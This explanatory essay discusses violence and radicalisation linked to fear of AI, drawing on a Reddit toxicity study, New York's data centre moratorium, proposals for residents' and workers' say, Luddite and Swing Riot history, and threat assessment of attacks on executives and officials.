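The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) describes a more general account by an international team. The team combines psychological theories of radicalisation with engineering knowledge of recommendation algorithms, generative AI and networks of automated accounts, and concludes that such systems can exploit or amplify a person's vulnerabilities. Their model is theoretical, so it can only set out how this might happen, and researchers still have to measure whether it does, although the university's announcement presents the increased risk as demonstrated. If the team is right, AI may contribute to extremism through what it recommends to people, regardless of what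 executives say about it.

People online can also hold a radical goal without calling for violence. The Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes target political violence* mentions Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement that shares Kaczynski's aim of dismantling the technological system altogether but wants to do it by legal and non-violent means. An analyst who judged people only by how extreme their aims were would wrongly group its supporters with those who support violence.

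*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest measurement of hostile talk about AI. It draws on 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026. Four of the communities discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it.

An AI model labelled the posts as toxic or not, and the researchers checked its labels against 766 posts labelled by people. They found that 30 percent of posts in the 21 partisan communities were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion, so an insult about somebody's AI-generated drawing would count. Most of this toxicity has nothing to do with violence.

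Supporters of AI were toxic too. In communities that defend AI, 67.2 percent of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it. The 30 percent figure therefore describes a quarrel between two camps, not the share of AI's critics who are hateful.

Zhang and colleagues also identified 3,312 posts or reports of what they call anti-AI actions. More than half of those in the partisan communities targeted the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, or the data used for training. The most common method was image cloaking, in which an artist alters a picture slightly so that an AI model can't learn properly from it. Only 4.6 percent involved data poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a model false material. These actions may annoy AI companies, and some may damage their products, but they don't injure anyone.

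The relationship between toxic posts and talk of action depended on whether the researchers compared communities or individuals. Communities that directed more of their toxic posts at AI's supporters also discussed cloaking, poisoning and similar methods more often. Within a single community, however, people who posted about such methods were less likely than other members to post anything toxic.

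This finding can't be applied directly to violence. The researchers excluded deleted and removed posts from their measure of toxicity, and moderators presumably remove the worst threats first. They also read only posts, not replies. And people who cloak their drawings have found a lawful way to act on their complaint, as PauseAI says its members have. But the finding is a reason for caution in studying fear of technology generally, not just on Reddit, because a link between hostile feeling and action across a whole population doesn't mean that the most hostile people are the ones who act.

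## What might lower the risk

Nobody can predict which few frightened people will turn violent, so most proposed remedies would instead change how executives talk, how governments regulate AI, or how much say residents and workers have. The evidence for these remedies is indirect, and some of it is two hundred years old. No one has tested them against violence over AI, and attacks are so rare that a remedy could halve their number without anyone being able to tell.

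### Softer forecasts

Abrams asks executives to rely on facts instead of fear, and Amodei has also called for sober discussion. In May 2026, the month after the attack on his home, Altman backed away from predicting a "jobs apocalypse".

The retreat could be honest. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics still found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and an executive who sees figures like that ought to lower his forecast. But he would be dishonest if he lowered it because it had made him unpopular, while his company went on planning for mass unemployment. The public can't easily tell which has happened, since executives would say the same thing in either case, so it would help if they explained what had changed their minds.

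Softer words seem less likely to prevent violence. In the British experiment, telling people that AI will replace jobs lowered their trust in the political establishment, so making fewer such forecasts might preserve a little trust. But the forecasts from 2025 are still online, and opponents of AI can keep sharing them whatever Altman says now.

Softer language also does nothing about lost jobs. A graduate who can't find work and hears that there is no jobs apocalypse may conclude that the industry, after frightening her, is now lying to her. She would also lose the one benefit of the old forecasts, in which the people building AI admitted that they might have something to do with her unemployment.

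Most of the proposals Abrams made in June were for governments. She thinks some people can come to see violence as the only answer once they lose trust in the political system, and that moratoriums on data centres "may release some of the pressure". In the longer run she wants the government to disentangle itself from the technology elite, which chief executives can't bring about by choosing their words better. She cites a January 2026 poll in which voters thought, by two to one, that the Trump administration was too close to the big technology companies.

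### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the first statewide data centre moratorium in the US. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's summary, the order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre that could use 50 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes.

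The pause lasts until another state department finishes studying how the industry affects the grid, the water supply, the air and the places where it builds. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described a delay of up to one year. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

The order is separate from a stricter bill that the state legislature had passed on 4 June. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the bill covers smaller data centres and would also make the industry pay the full cost of supplying it with power and water. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, thought she would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers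 top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, reported that it was still awaiting her decision on 2 September.

| | Executive Order No. 62 | Senate Bill 10642 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data centre covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | All new approvals from the state's environmental department |
| How long | Until the state finishes its study, which Hochul expects to take about a year | One year |
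| Main exemptions | Centres mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, among others | Centres already under construction; facilities that public research institutions run for research |
| Status | In effect since 14 July 2026 | Passed by the legislature; unsigned in early September |

Despite the publicity, other states have been slow to follow New York. In a briefing for its members, the North Dakota Legislature counted 15 states with moratorium bills introduced in the 2025–26 session. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to copy New York, though most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it made no exception for a project with local support.

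Some states have chosen other restrictions. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's alert for developers, reports that Texas halted new grid connections for data centres until its grid operator completes an audit, and that Pennsylvania adopted what its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation". The firm also counts more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions.

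### Whether regulation rewards violence

Someone who approved of the Indianapolis shooting might find the order of events encouraging. A gunman fired at a councillor's home in April, New York's legislature voted in June, and the governor signed her order in July. If people come to believe that violence produced the moratorium, a few may try it again.

According to the Program on Extremism's summary of the July panel, Veilleux-Lepage replied that regulation keeps grievances inside institutions, and so is more than a concession to those grievances. He argued that a resident who can still win something from the state has a reason to keep dealing with it.

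Opponents of data centres were getting results by ordinary political means before either of the April attacks. In 2025, legislators across all 50 states introduced more than 200 bills on where data centres may go, how much energy they use and what tax breaks they get, according to McGuireWoods. Over 40 became law. A governor who dropped her plans after the shooting would have let one gunman undo what thousands of peaceful people had worked for. Officials can weaken the false lesson that violence works by saying publicly whose petitions and testimony persuaded them.

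That answers the charge of rewarding violence, but it doesn't show that regulation reduces violence. Researchers could study this by comparing threats against officials in places with and without local bans. They would also need figures from before each ban, because people were probably angrier to begin with in the towns that pass bans. Officials there might receive more threats than officials in neighbouring towns even if the ban had calmed people down.

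Moratoriums are also temporary, and in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution argue that governments still have to hold the companies accountable. If New York spends a year studying water and electricity and then approves the same projects on the same terms, residents may well feel that the state was only waiting for them to lose interest. According to Veilleux-Lepage's theory, they would be angrier than if there had been no pause, because they would have tried the lawful route and seen it fail.

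Some people have demands that no state permit office can meet. A pause in New York does nothing for someone who fears human extinction if companies can train the same models in Texas.

### A say for residents and workers

Lubrano told the July panel that companies should "build with, not next to" the communities around them. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano gives two reasons: people harmed by progress deserve a voice in shaping it, and ignoring or repressing their concerns might make extremism more likely. The first reason is moral and would hold even if the second were wrong.

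Under New York's unsigned bill, for example, a developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before the state could issue a permit. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with an explanation of the project's expected energy and water use and of every public subsidy it had received or applied for. The developer would have to pay for the hearing and for improvements such as heat pumps and solar panels for residents, or drinking-water systems and noise reduction for the whole town.

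The hearing gives residents information and a chance to object, but no veto. People who hear the words "build with" may expect more, and a hearing held after officials have already decided could annoy them more than no hearing at all. Gibson's constituents in Indianapolis had objected loudly to the data centre before the vote. The shooting shows that a chance to object doesn't always prevent violence, but it hardly proves that consultation fails, since only one person is known to have responded violently.

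The payments raise a different problem. A new heat pump is useful, but a resident who worries about the water supply may take it as a sign that the company has no better answer. Hochul ordered the state's development agency to write a Community Investment Framework, meant to help towns negotiate with developers. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* gives the deadline as 12 September 2026, though *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by Reinvent Albany, gives it as November. Reinvent Albany, which monitors the state government, wants the money to go into improvements for the whole community and not into "goodies to buy off individual residents".

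All this is easier to arrange for a data centre than for a labour market. People who live near a data centre can attend a permit hearing, but a copywriter whose clients have switched to chatbots has no similar meeting to attend. Both speakers at the panel thought it essential to communicate more with workers in industries that AI threatens, though telling workers about a change doesn't give them a say in it.

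Companies can also contribute money, but RAISE US began with about $500 million, or about $330 for each of the estimated 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which is too little to retrain anyone. Amodei has suggested redistributing perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn from their models, which could raise much more as the industry grows but would require a law. Money would also do more for lost income than for lost status, which Veilleux-Lepage thinks matters at least as much to junior lawyers and consultants.

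### What happened after earlier machine-breaking

Veilleux-Lepage believes that violence against machines receded where regulation and welfare eventually arrived. The Luddites are a poor example. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. The attacks had mostly died out by 1817. Parliament did not legalise trade unions until 1824 and passed its first effective factory law only in 1833, so neither reform can have stopped the Luddites. Troops, hangings and changes in trade are more likely explanations. Reform may have helped to prevent later outbreaks, but that is harder to show.

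The Swing Riots of 1830 offer better evidence about causes. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used old newspaper advertisements to identify the parishes that had the machines and found that riots were more common there. The connection was weaker near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work.

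This supports the theory of unanswered harm more than the theory about evangelism. The labourers knew without any forecast what threshing machines would do to their winter wages. It also suggests that other jobs prevent unrest better than reassurance does, although a crowd of hungry labourers in 1830 is very different from a lone attacker who has read about superintelligence.

The Swing riots of 1830 are evidence that violence can achieve political change. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, found that constituencies close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Those politicians passed the Great Reform Act the next year. But the rioters gained very little. The courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia, the Act gave hardly any farm labourers the vote, and in 1834 Parliament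 made poor relief harsher. The labourers also had no lawful way to change the government, whereas an American who dislikes data centres can vote against the councillor who approved one.

Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, draws a different lesson from the same period in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*. He argues that organisation usually prevents violence, at least at first, because an organised group can bargain, sue and lobby, and its leaders have a stake in keeping it legal. His modern example is the 28,000-member union of New York's taxi and rideshare drivers. It campaigned peacefully against driverless taxis until the state withdrew a proposal to allow them and the city let a testing permit lapse.

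The example is encouraging but is weak evidence by itself. Hardly any non-union workers have attacked anything either, so the drivers would probably have stayed peaceful without a union. The union did clearly win, though. Lundberg's stronger point is that most young office workers, who are now finding it hard to get a first job, have no union that could win anything for them.

He adds that organisation can also raise the risk. In the late nineteenth century, anarchists took up the scattered anger of industrial workers, recast it as a fight against the whole system and assassinated six heads of state. So it matters who does the organising and what they promise. A union that wants a severance package or a residents' group that wants a smaller data centre can settle, but the extremists Lubrano describes would not accept a compromise because they want to abolish the technological system.

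Lundberg thinks the fear of extinction is dangerous for a similar reason. Anger about a lost job has what he calls a natural ceiling, because a concrete remedy would satisfy the person, whereas someone convinced that AI will end the species may find almost any act justified. This fairly describes a few individuals. But PauseAI's members share that fear, and they ask for a treaty, a concrete remedy, though a very ambitious one. For them, a movement with rules against violence may serve the same purpose as a union does for taxi drivers.

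### Guarding people and watching for intent

Regulation and organising take years, and in the meantime some people need protection. Lubrano recommends carefully assessing threats to people who represent the technology industry and sharing those assessments among companies, universities and government agencies. He also wants important infrastructure to have enough spare capacity that one failure does not bring down the rest. That would be worth doing anyway, since it also helps against storms and hostile states.

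Guarding one target well can lead an attacker to choose another. Veilleux-Lepage warned the panel about this effect, called substitution, and research on older forms of terrorism supports him. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. If companies protect only their most famous executives, they may shift some of the danger to people with less money and no security staff.

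Attackers probably won't always switch to a different target, because some want one particular person. The practical response is to offer threat assessment based on the danger someone faces rather than their rank.

Abrams proposes a narrow rule for policing. Intelligence agencies should look for signs of violent intent and of preparation to act, apply the law equally to both political sides and avoid expanding surveillance. Under this rule, they would ignore complaints about electricity bills, which Philadelphia's analysts listed as a warning sign. Lundberg, by contrast, complains that nobody is treating this year's graduates "as a security question". But graduates who learned that the police saw their unemployment as a threat would have another grievance.

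Applying Abrams's rule might have identified the man accused of attacking Altman's home. He reportedly suggested on a podcast that people should be "Luigi'ing" chief executives, which would have been a good reason to look at him. His fear of extinction would not have been, because millions of people share it.

But violent talk is common too. Lubrano records that some people wrote online after the attack that it "should be a nightly occurrence", and almost all of them presumably had no plan to act. An analyst who reads only public posts will struggle to tell them from someone preparing an attack, because preparation mostly happens out of sight. Friends and colleagues are better placed to notice it. Members of Stop AI warned the police about one of their own founders within days, and they would probably have hesitated if they had thought the police were also keeping a file on their protests.
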